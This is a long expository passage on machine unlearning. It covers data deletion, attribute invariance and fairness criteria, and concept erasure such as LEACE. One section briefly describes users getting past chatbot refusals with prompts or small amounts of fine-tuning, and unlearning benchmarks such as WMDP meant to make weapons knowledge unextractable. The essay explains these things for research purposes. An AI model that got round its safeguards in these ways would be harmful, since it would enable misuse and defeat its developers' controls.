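# Invariance and Ignorance: Two Different Goals Called Unlearning

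## What unlearning first meant and how the word spread

Machine unlearning means changing a machine-learning model so that something in its training no longer affects it. The term dates from 2015, when it meant honouring a request to delete somebody's data. Researchers have since applied it to quite different tasks, such as making models less biased and making chatbots useless to people who want to build weapons.

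Two imaginary systems illustrate the difference between these goals. The first is a CV screener that scores job applications, and gender should not affect its scores. An applicant's gender is not secret, so unlearning it means only that it no longer influences the score. The second is a biology assistant that answers questions from students and laboratory staff, and it should be unable to help anyone make a pathogen. Here the information itself is dangerous, so unlearning it means that even a determined person cannot get it out of the assistant.

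### Weights, representations and prompts

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train the model by running it on many examples, called training data, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring its outputs closer to the ones they want. The screener's training data might be past applications and recruiters' decisions on them. The assistant's would be an enormous amount of text, including virology papers. After training, the model runs without the examples. Their effect remains in the weights, but it is spread over millions or billions of numbers, and no particular number belongs to a particular applicant. Deleting the file that holds her application therefore doesn't change the model.

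The model turns its input into intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, and uses them to compute its output. The screener turns an application into a representation, then into a score. A representation can contain information that doesn't affect the output. It can also contain information that nobody entered explicitly. For example, an application with no box for gender may still mention a women's football team, which hints at the applicant's gender.

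Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it, usually with a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. A prompt, the text a user types in, does not change the weights. If someone pastes a virology paper into the prompt, the assistant may be able to answer questions about it for the rest of the conversation, even if its weights hold no knowledge of virology. If the prompt instead tells the assistant to pretend it knows nothing about viruses, any knowledge of them in the weights remains.

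### Deleting one person's record

The word "unlearning" is older than the privacy problem. *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) simulated small networks that stored patterns and, as a side effect, formed false memories that blended the real ones. Running the learning rule gently in reverse, from random starting points, made the false memories harder to reach. The aim was to improve recall, not to remove any stored item. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) used "decremental unlearning" in a sense much closer to the modern one. Its method removed one training example from a classifier and produced exactly the classifier that training without that example would have produced. The purpose was to estimate accuracy on new data efficiently.

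In 2015 Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* added the word "machine" to "unlearning". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits them with coining "unlearning" itself, but the two earlier papers had already used the word. Cao and Yang's main motive was privacy, which gave ordinary people a reason to care. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court, but removing a link or a file does not change a model already trained on the contents. Researchers had shown that an attacker could use a model for setting doses of the drug warfarin, along with some demographic details about a patient, to infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Cao and Yang had more everyday motives too. A member of their laboratory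 lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he had deleted the search.

Privacy law made the problem urgent. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act, both of which let people have their personal data deleted. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020), a blog post accompanying a paper on the subject, raises the question of what should happen to an organisation's models when users who once agreed to share their data ask for it back. The question matters because deep-learning models memorise some of their training data without anyone intending it.

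The obvious way to unlearn a record is to remove it and retrain the model from scratch, but that is slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day to retrain on one real data set. Cao and Yang's faster method works for models that depend on their training data only through sums. For instance, a simple spam filter uses the number of spam messages that contain the word "prize", the number of ordinary messages that do, and the total number of each kind. To delete a message, the operator subtracts one from every count that included it and recalculates the probabilities. The result is identical to retraining, and the method took less than a second for Zozzle.

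Cao and Yang measured success by what they called completeness, the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. Three of their four test systems reached 100%, and the fourth, a spam filter for social networks, reached 99.4%. Completeness doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so inputs on which both systems make the same mistake still raise the score.

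### The retrained model as the standard

Later researchers kept that standard and named its parts. The forget set contains the examples to delete, the retain set contains everything else, and the reference model is the one that training on the retain set alone would have produced. For large neural networks, which can't be reduced to a few counts, most methods aim only to approximate the reference model with much less computation than retraining.

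"Close" needs a definition, and one complication is that training involves chance. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so two runs on the same data end in slightly different models. The comparison therefore has to be between two probability distributions over possible models. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, $D$ is the full training data, $S$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the deletion procedure. For every set $R$ of possible models,

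$$\Pr\big(A(D \setminus S) \in R\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big(U(A(D), S, D) \in R\big) + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. In words: whatever kind of model one cares to look for, deletion produces it about as often as honest retraining does. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a little extra slack. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero. If retraining would give a certain kind of model 20% of the time, deletion has to give it between about 18% and 22% of the time. With both numbers at zero the two distributions are identical. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, call that exact unlearning and regard it as rarely attainable for large models.

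Under this definition, a model that has correctly deleted an example may still predict it correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three examples still gets the two circles right, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Both outcomes are correct deletion, since the model does what it would have done had it never seen the deleted examples.

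How much changes depends on how far the model had memorised the example rather than learned it from patterns in the rest of the data. One standard measure is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because a model would predict "chair" only if it had trained on the mistake. A typical cat photograph with the correct label scores near zero.

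Suppose a nurse with ten years' experience asks the owners of the CV screener to delete her old application. If the retain set holds thousands of similar nurses, the reference model gives her much the same score as before, and the screener should too. A screener that suddenly started scoring her incorrectly would fail the standard. Checking that a model does badly on the forget set therefore doesn't show whether deletion has worked.

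### From records to attributes

In 2018 the word appeared in computer vision, where what was to be unlearned was different. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) set out to estimate people's ages from photographs of film actors. The women in the data tended to be younger than the men, and an ordinary network learned this pattern, so it tended to guess too low for women and too high for men. The paper's method, "joint learning and unlearning", alternates between two steps. First, a small classifier learns to predict gender from the network's representation of a face. Then the network, while still training to predict age, changes its representation so that the classifier's answers move towards an even split between male and female. In plots of the test faces' representations, men and women formed separate clusters with the ordinary network but were mixed together after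 unlearning.

The method keeps every photograph in the data and even needs gender labels to work. If it succeeds, it removes the trace of one property across all the photographs at once. Later in 2018, *Learning Not to Learn* used the word in the same way, for networks that learn to categorise "while unlearning the bias". *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) applied both techniques to the diagnosis of melanoma, where a classifier can pick up on the instrument that took an image or on stray artefacts in it.

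The plainest explanation of the new meaning also came from medical imaging. Brain scans differ depending on the scanner, which complicates pooling data from several hospitals. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, adapted the same alternating scheme to predict age from scans in three data sets. They explained "unlearned" in parentheses as removed from the internal representation. Unlearning succeeded if a classifier could identify the scanner from the representation no better than chance, a test that involves no retrained reference model.

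In 2022, Guo, Guo and colleagues used both vocabularies in *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*. They opened with privacy law and deletion requests, then proposed that people should be able to have attributes removed as well as records, such as whether a face wears glasses or its age range. They believed they were the first to study machine unlearning at the level of attributes. Perhaps they were the first to call it that, but Alvi and colleagues had been unlearning gender four years earlier. Guo and colleagues also tried to apply the old standard to attributes, asking that the unlearned model's representations match those of a model that had learned from every feature except the unwanted one. They recognized that this was difficult, because a developer can remove one person's photographs from a data set and retrain, but cannot remove age from a photograph and keep the face. For attributes of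 this kind, a developer can define the reference model in an equation but cannot simply train it.

### From attributes to dangerous knowledge

The third use came out of worries about chatbots. Companies train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users kept finding prompts that got round the refusals, and a little fine-tuning could undo the safety training. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, a December 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a model in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge its job requires. Its recurring example was a model without knowledge useful for bioterrorism. Such a model should pass a school biology exam but fail a test, in any language, on making novel pathogens, even after fine-tuning on small amounts of data. Ideally, it should be no help even to someone who pastes the relevant papers into the prompt.

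Three months later, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave this line of work a way to measure its results. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of four-choice questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A method does well if the model's score falls on these questions but holds up on general ones. The appeal is that if the knowledge really is gone, a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain it. In two short paragraphs, the paper traces the history of its method from privacy law and the deletion of specific samples, through the erasure of "broader concepts such as gender", to the removal of knowledge about weapons science.

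AI safety research kept the old terms but changed their meaning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), which uses the WMDP data, the forget set contains information about a domain such as enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set contains information worth preserving, such as general biology. The documents in the forget set are samples that represent a topic, and nobody has asked for those particular documents to be deleted. The measure of success also changed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that unlearning began as a way to protect privacy and copyright, but it sets a target that no deletion request implied. The model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even under attacks designed to extract knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after small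 amounts of fine-tuning.

### Two goals, and data deletion

The screener and the assistant call for two properties that are best named separately. Invariance means that a model's output, or an internal representation, does not depend on a named attribute of the input. Ignorance means that nobody can extract a named body of knowledge from the model within a stated budget of effort. Data deletion, the original meaning of unlearning, is a third goal, and Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it alone.

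Data deletion alone achieves neither of the other two goals. If the recruiters in the screener's training data favoured men, perfectly deleting a few hundred applications will normally leave a screener that favours men, because the remaining applications reflect the same preference. Oesterling and colleagues treat fairness as a separate requirement for this sort of reason, and found that fairness and deletion can conflict. Common fairness methods compare applicants across groups during training, so each person's influence on the model depends on everyone else's data, but most efficient deletion methods assume that each record contributes independently.

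Deleting one virology paper from the assistant's training data would not remove the knowledge, because other papers cover the same material. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that deleting data would amount to removing a topic if the forget set contained every training example of that topic, but in practice a developer may be unable to list them all. A reader's comment under *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* describes a harder case, in which a model might learn from ordinary, individually innocuous textbooks how to advise on acquiring biological weapons.

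## What it means for a model to be invariant to an attribute

"Gender should not affect the score" can mean at least three things, and a screener can satisfy one while violating the others. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not matter, here gender, and let $W$ be the task label, whether the applicant is qualified. $X$ is the application, and $\hat Y$ is the screener's decision, 1 for "select" and 0 for "reject".

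### Independence and separation

Independence means that the decision and the attribute are statistically unrelated, written $\hat Y \perp Z$. For a yes-or-no decision this comes to

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Z = \text{man}) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Z = \text{woman}).$$

In words, the screener selects the same share of men as of women. Separation, written $\hat Y \perp Z \mid W$, compares only applicants who have the same true label:

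$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid W = w, Z = \text{man}) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid W = w, Z = \text{woman}) \quad \text{for } w = 0 \text{ and } w = 1.$$

Here qualified men have the same chance of selection as qualified women, and unqualified men have the same chance as unqualified women. A score or a representation can replace $\hat Y$ in either definition, and then its whole distribution has to match. Fairness researchers often call independence "demographic parity" or "statistical parity". They call separation "equalized odds", after *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016).

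Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A perfect screener selects those 500 people. It satisfies separation because it selects every qualified applicant and no unqualified one, whatever their gender. But it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so it violates independence. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) states that a perfect predictor always satisfies separation and violates independence whenever the label and the attribute are associated. Likewise, the women among Alvi and colleagues' film actors tended to be younger than the men, so accurate age estimates would have to differ by gender on average.

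To satisfy independence with the same 500 places, the screener has to select 250 men and 250 women. Even with perfect information about who is qualified, it has to reject 50 qualified men and accept 50 unqualified women. A qualified man then has an 83% chance of selection and a qualified woman has a 100% chance, so separation fails.

Independence also permits much worse choices. The screener could select 250 qualified men and 250 randomly chosen women, only about 100 of whom would be qualified. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), describes a company that hires from two groups at equal rates but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people hired from the second group then perform worse, which gives that group a bad track record. *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011),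 includes a deliberate version of this among its objections to statistical parity, in which somebody picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later.

### Why independence and separation conflict

The clash in the example is not an accident of the numbers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version, and the idea fits in a few lines. Assume separation holds. Then a qualified applicant has some chance $t$ of selection and an unqualified one some chance $u$, and both numbers are the same for men and women. If $\pi_z$ is the share of group $z$ that is qualified, the selection rate of the group is

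$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Z = z) = u + \pi_z\,(t - u),$$

and the two groups' rates differ by

$$(\pi_{\text{man}} - \pi_{\text{woman}})\,(t - u).$$

Independence requires this difference to be zero, so either the two groups contain the same share of qualified people or $t = u$. If $t = u$, the screener selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart. In the example the shares differ by 0.2, so the gap closes only if $t = u$. The perfect screener has $t - u = 1$ and hence a gap of 20 percentage points. A screener that selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants has a gap of 12 points (56% against 44%).

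He and colleagues extend the argument from decisions to any score computed from a representation. If the representation is independent of $Z$, and $W$ and $Z$ are associated, then any score that is informative about $W$ must depend on $Z$ among people with the same $W$. They also prove a version that concerns only averages of linear scores, which matters because some of the best-known erasure methods make guarantees only about those averages.

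The result requires a label with only two values, as *Classification* points out. Suppose instead that applicants are weak, middling or strong, in proportions of 20, 60 and 20% among men and 40, 20 and 40% among women. A screener that selects no weak applicants, half of the middling ones and all the strong ones selects 50% of each gender. It satisfies both criteria and is useful. The conflict can also disappear if only one kind of error has to match, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes. With 600 places instead of 500, the original screener could select all 300 qualified men, all 200 qualified women and 100 unqualified women. The selection rates are then equal and no qualified person is rejected, but all the unqualified people selected are women.

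### Counterfactual invariance

Independence and separation both compare groups. Neither concerns what would have happened to a particular applicant, and that is what people often have in mind when they complain of discrimination. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the individual version, which they call counterfactual invariance. It requires of a predictor $f$ that

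$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z',$$

where $X(z)$ is the input that would have existed if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had been altered. For the screener, this means that no applicant would have received a different decision had their gender been different.

If applications carried random serial numbers, a screener could select men with even numbers and women with odd ones. It would select half the men and half the women, among both the qualified and the unqualified, so it would satisfy both independence and separation. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

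The relation between the group and individual versions has caused confusion in the literature. Rosenblatt and Witter's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argued that the two are nearly the same. Silva's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responded with a counterexample more realistic than the serial numbers. It adjusts each test result by subtracting the average for the applicant's own group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If results follow a bell curve in each group, the adjusted scores have identical distributions, so independence holds. The individual version requires that a man who scored one standard deviation above the male average would have scored one standard deviation above the female average had he been a woman. Whether he would have depends on how the two possible results are correlated,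 which no data set can show because each person supplies only one of them.

A model can also be counterfactually invariant to an attribute without its predictions being independent of that attribute. Dinsdale and colleagues wanted to pool brain scans from different scanners. Suppose one of the scanners is at a hospital that serves a retirement town. A model that predicts age from the scan and ignores the scanner's effects on the image will still predict higher ages at that hospital because the patients are older, so its predictions are not independent of the scanner.

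Veitch and colleagues show that the group property implied by counterfactual invariance depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. If the label causes the input, as age affects a brain scan, counterfactual invariance implies separation. If the input causes the label, as the text of a product review affects how many readers mark it "helpful", it implies independence, provided that the way the data were collected did not itself link the label to the attribute. Neither group property guarantees counterfactual invariance. Since independence and separation usually conflict, a developer who enforces the wrong one may discard useful information without getting any closer to counterfactual invariance.

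Nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly, because the counterfactual applications don't exist. Testers often approximate them by editing the input, for example by replacing a female name with a male one. This tests less than the definition requires. If gender influenced which subjects an applicant studied or which jobs she was offered, the application she would have sent as a man would differ in more than the name. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, and the data don't determine that choice.

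The choice of definition can have large consequences. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which applied the idea to fairness before Veitch and colleagues generalised it, considers loans in a world where prejudiced employers turn away members of one group. Those people then default more often because they have less work. A bank that predicted every default correctly would satisfy separation but fail the paper's test, because group membership is a cause of the defaults.

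### Why deleting the gender field fails

The simplest way to attempt invariance to gender is to remove the gender field and train on the remaining data. This usually fails because of proxies, which are features that correlate with the attribute and can stand in for it. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, mention a recruiting model that favoured men even after its developers had removed explicit gender markers, because features such as attendance at an all-women college remained.

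Many weak proxies can together reveal a deleted field. *Classification* illustrates this with features whose averages differ only slightly between two groups. If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and the features are otherwise unrelated, one feature identifies the group correctly 54% of the time, a hundred together do so 84% of the time, and four hundred about 98%. A model with that many features will reconstruct the deleted field if the field helped to predict the training labels, so the classifier stays essentially the same.

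*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) suggests how hard it is to remove signs of gender and ethnicity from a job application by hand. Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 neutral CVs for jobs in Singapore and turned them into 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. None contained a name. The language models they tested inferred gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 means no errors, mainly from hobbies and activities. When 18 models compared or scored the CVs, they tended to favour markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The researchers chose the markers from common stereotypes ("building custom PCs", "baking pastries"), so real CVs probably reveal less.

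Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found proxies that language models, not applicants, had introduced into CVs. They had the models write German CVs from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of single words could still reliably identify which CVs had been written for a woman's name, because the CVs differed in their choice of formally neutral near-synonyms. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

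Deleting the field can even create a dependence on the attribute. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sees only the colour will overcharge them, but one that also knows race can correct for it. In the simplest linear version, the preference for red is $X = Z + U$, where $Z$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness, so subtracting $Z$ from $X$ leaves $U$, which predicts accidents.

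### Why invariance usually requires knowing the attribute

The red car illustrates a general argument against blindness that Dwork and colleagues made early on. In their example, one group steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting for economics will choose the wrong members of the first group, even if it takes equal shares of both. It makes this error because it ignores group membership, when the same qualification indicates different levels of talent in the two groups.

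Equal selection rates need group information for a simpler reason. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the screener has to reject some qualified men and accept some unqualified women, which amounts to using a different threshold for each gender. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that, more generally, the most useful decision rule with equal selection rates normally uses the sensitive attribute twice, once to estimate each person's chance of success and once to set the threshold. The exceptions tend to be trivial, such as selecting everybody.

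Methods that change the representation don't necessarily require each new applicant's gender. But He and colleagues state that fitting any eraser, a transformation that removes an attribute from representations, requires labels of $Z$. Once fitted, their own eraser works on new inputs without such labels. So a company may need to collect gender for a sample of applicants even if it never asks later ones. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) observes that neither the group criteria nor the counterfactual ones can be applied directly when demographic records are incomplete.

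### What the label reveals and what the representation adds

Formal definitions of attribute removal in unlearning research often require the representation to be independent of the attribute $Z$. Xu and Strohmer use independence to define what they call feature unlearning, and leave conditional versions such as separation to future work. Independence guarantees that nobody who sees only the representation can learn anything about $Z$ from it. But people often know the task label as well, and independence may then give no protection.

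He et al. give a minimal example. Let $W$ and $Z$ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the representation $E$ be $W \oplus Z$ ("W XOR Z"), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| $W$ | $Z$ | $E = W \oplus Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If $E$ is 1, the case is in the second or third row. These rows are equally likely, and $Z$ is 1 in only one of them, so $E$ alone gives no information about $Z$. But $E$ and $W$ together determine $Z$. The representation therefore satisfies independence and completely violates separation, even though the two criteria don't conflict here, since $W$ and $Z$ are unrelated.

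The opposite case, where the label itself helps predict the attribute, is also common. In the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues use, $W$ is a collapsed lung and $Z$ is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A tube appears in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a decent guess about the tube without looking at the image. Following earlier work, He and colleagues call this imputation. They use the term conditional leakage for what the image's representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

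Information theory separates the two neatly. Let $I(A;B)$ be the mutual information between two quantities, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Then

$$I(E, W; Z) = I(W; Z) + I(E; Z \mid W).$$

The left side is everything that the representation and the label together reveal about the attribute. The first term on the right is imputation, which no change to the representation can reduce. The second is conditional leakage. Independence requires a different quantity, $I(E;Z)$, to be zero. In the XOR example, $I(E;Z)$ is zero but conditional leakage is one bit. If the perfect screener's representation holds only the qualification, conditional leakage is zero but $I(E;Z)$ is about 0.03 bits, because 60% of the qualified applicants are men.

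An auditor therefore needs to compare any attack on the representation with a baseline attack that uses only the label. Suppose an attacker sees a random man and a random woman and has to say which is which. An attacker who uses only the qualification label, and guesses when both people have the same one, is right 60% of the time in the example with 1,000 applicants. In general, this baseline is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\beta|$, where $\beta$ is the difference between the two groups' shares with $W = 1$. For the chest X-rays it is about 89%. An attack on the representation that beats the baseline proves conditional leakage, but one that does worse proves little. It may miss information that is there, as any attack that uses only $E$ must in the XOR example.

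### Decisions that should depend on group differences

Some people reject invariance as a goal because they think treating groups identically is sometimes wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, so a correct answer about it has to depend on gender. It also argues that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than saying the same of a girl. Its benchmark of 16,000 questions tests whether language models recognise such differences, and the results suggest that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that models can often recognise the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Making models identify the differences before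 deciding improved results significantly across ten models. *Classification* notes a similar problem in medicine, where the right medication sometimes correlates with race for legitimate reasons and removing that correlation can harm patients.

These are good objections to independence, but much weaker ones to separation. If $W$ is the correct answer to the question about the draft, a model that always answers correctly satisfies separation, however much its answers differ between men and women. So the reply is that the target has to be conditional: the output should not depend on the attribute beyond what some legitimate reason accounts for. That reason need not be the task label. For any chosen variable $V$, such as education, one can require

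$$\hat Y \perp Z \mid V,$$

so that applicants with the same education have the same chance of selection, whatever their gender. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) has a case where this matters, a loan applicant whose employment history lists "nurse". The word strongly suggests a woman, but a bank can hardly assess a loan without looking at employment. Conditioning on occupation lets the bank use the word for what it says about income and job security, and forbids any further difference between men and women in the same occupation.

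It is then hard to decide which reasons are legitimate. An employer who wanted to exclude women could demand a degree that the job doesn't need and that fewer women hold, and a test that conditions on education would not detect this. Conditioning on the task label has the same weakness when the label results from discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Likewise, if recruiters used to pass over capable women, the label "qualified" in the screener's training data partly reflects whom the recruiters liked, and a screener can satisfy separation on those records while continuing the recruiters' preference. No formula can correct such a label, and *Classification* suggests that where people cannot agree on an adequate one, it may be right to stop using machine learning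 for the decision.

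## Erasing an attribute from representations, and what can still be recovered

If the screener's representation of an application contains no information about gender, neither the score nor anything else computed from the representation can depend on gender. Removing an attribute at this stage, which researchers call concept erasure, could therefore do more than correcting a single score. It could also help organisations that share representations instead of raw data, such as a hospital that releases representations of its X-rays to other research groups. But it is hard to tell whether the information is gone or is only in a form that one particular classifier cannot detect.

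### Training a network against a classifier

Alvi and colleagues' "joint learning and unlearning" is an early example of adversarial training. An encoder $h$ turns inputs into representations, a network $f$ predicts the task label $W$ from them, and an adversary $c$ predicts the attribute $Z$. In its general form, training looks for

$$\min_{h,\,f}\;\max_{c}\;\; L_W\big(f(h(X))\big) - \lambda\, L_Z\big(c(h(X))\big),$$

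where $L_W$ and $L_Z$ are the errors on the label and on the attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of erasure. Instead of alternating between the two sides, as Alvi and colleagues did, many implementations train them together with a "gradient-reversal layer", which flips the sign of the adversary's corrections before they reach the encoder.

If the adversary ends up guessing, the attribute may be gone from the representation, or the adversary may have failed to keep up with an encoder that changed at every step. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this in 2018 on demographic attributes in text. As Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues recount in *LEACE* (2023), they could often train a new adversary to recover what adversarial training had supposedly removed. Researchers still test erasure by training new classifiers afterwards.

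### Making the group averages equal

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", edits finished representations with a single formula instead of training networks against each other. It comes with a proof that the erasure works, but only against linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

It proves a property called guardedness. A representation $E$ guards $Z$ against a class of predictors if none of them can predict $Z$ with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores $E$. Linear guardedness means that this holds for all linear predictors and all convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss for the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is the logistic loss commonly used to train classifiers.

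Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to something much easier to check. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average representations of the two groups, then

$$E \text{ linearly guards } Z \iff \mu_1 = \mu_0 \iff \operatorname{Cov}(E, Z) = 0.$$

The two conditions on the right are equivalent because $\operatorname{Cov}(E,Z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $p$ is the share of people with $Z=1$. Equal averages are enough to stop a linear predictor from beating a constant guess. If we move every man to the men's average and every woman to the women's, the predictor's average output for each group stays the same, and because the loss is convex, its expected loss falls or stays the same. When the two averages are equal, this move puts everyone at one point, so the predictor gives everyone the same output and does no better than a constant guess. Its loss on the original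 data is at least as high, so it cannot beat a constant guess there either. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor with a small weight in the direction of the difference will beat the constant guess under the logistic loss.

An eraser therefore has to make the averages equal, and many edits would do that, including replacing every representation with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by mean squared distance, of all the edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant. Its formula is

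$$r(e) = e - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(e - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. From right to left, the formula first subtracts the average and "whitens" the result, which means rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. The projection $P$ then picks out the component along the direction in which the whitened group averages differ. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result from $e$ removes that component. For an attribute with two values, LEACE deletes one direction and leaves the rest.

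A two-coordinate example shows what whitening adds. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, the first correlates with gender, the second does not, and their correlation with each other is 0.8. Setting the first coordinate to zero would make the averages equal, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second, its best linear prediction from information that does not correlate with gender. This also makes the averages equal, but the mean squared change is only 0.36.

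Belrose and colleagues tried this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, which they turned into representations with BERT, an early language model. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within each profession, they also compared how often the classifier identified the profession correctly for women and for men. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, however, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guardedness doesn't prevent this, because it equalises averages over all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within a profession.

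Another experiment tested how much language models rely on parts of speech by removing linear information about them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several models. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so the researchers edited the layers in order and fitted each eraser to the output of the layers already edited. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 for LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 3.20 for Pythia 12B, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only the frequency of each word or word fragment. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to depend heavily on this information. An older eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24. Using only that method would have led the researchers to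 overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech, because the eraser also damaged other information.

### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose a representation is a single number. In group A it is $-1$ or $+1$, equally often, and in group B it is always 0. The average is 0 in both groups, so the representation linearly guards the group and LEACE would leave it unchanged. Yet its absolute value reveals the group every time.

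Even a simple cut-off does well here. If the groups are the same size, guessing "A" above 0.5 and "B" below it is right for everyone in B and half of A, or 75% of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses and not accuracy. Code A as 1 and B as 0, and let a linear predictor output $\tfrac12 + wx$. Its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 w^2,$$

so the best slope is $w = 0$, a constant guess. Any other slope moves the prediction for $+1$ towards the right answer and the prediction for $-1$ equally far away from it, and squared error penalises the bad prediction more than it rewards the good one. Accuracy counts a wildly wrong prediction as just one mistake.

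The same gap affects decisions. If the number were a screener's score and 0.5 its cut-off, the screener would select half of group A and nobody from group B, although the two groups have the same average score. Belrose and colleagues state that linear guardedness gives every linear classifier "statistical parity", but they define parity as equal average outputs across groups, whereas independence, as defined for the screener, requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

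They also doubt that anyone can block all nonlinear predictors without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in an encrypted form that no practical classifier would find but someone with the key could read.

### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

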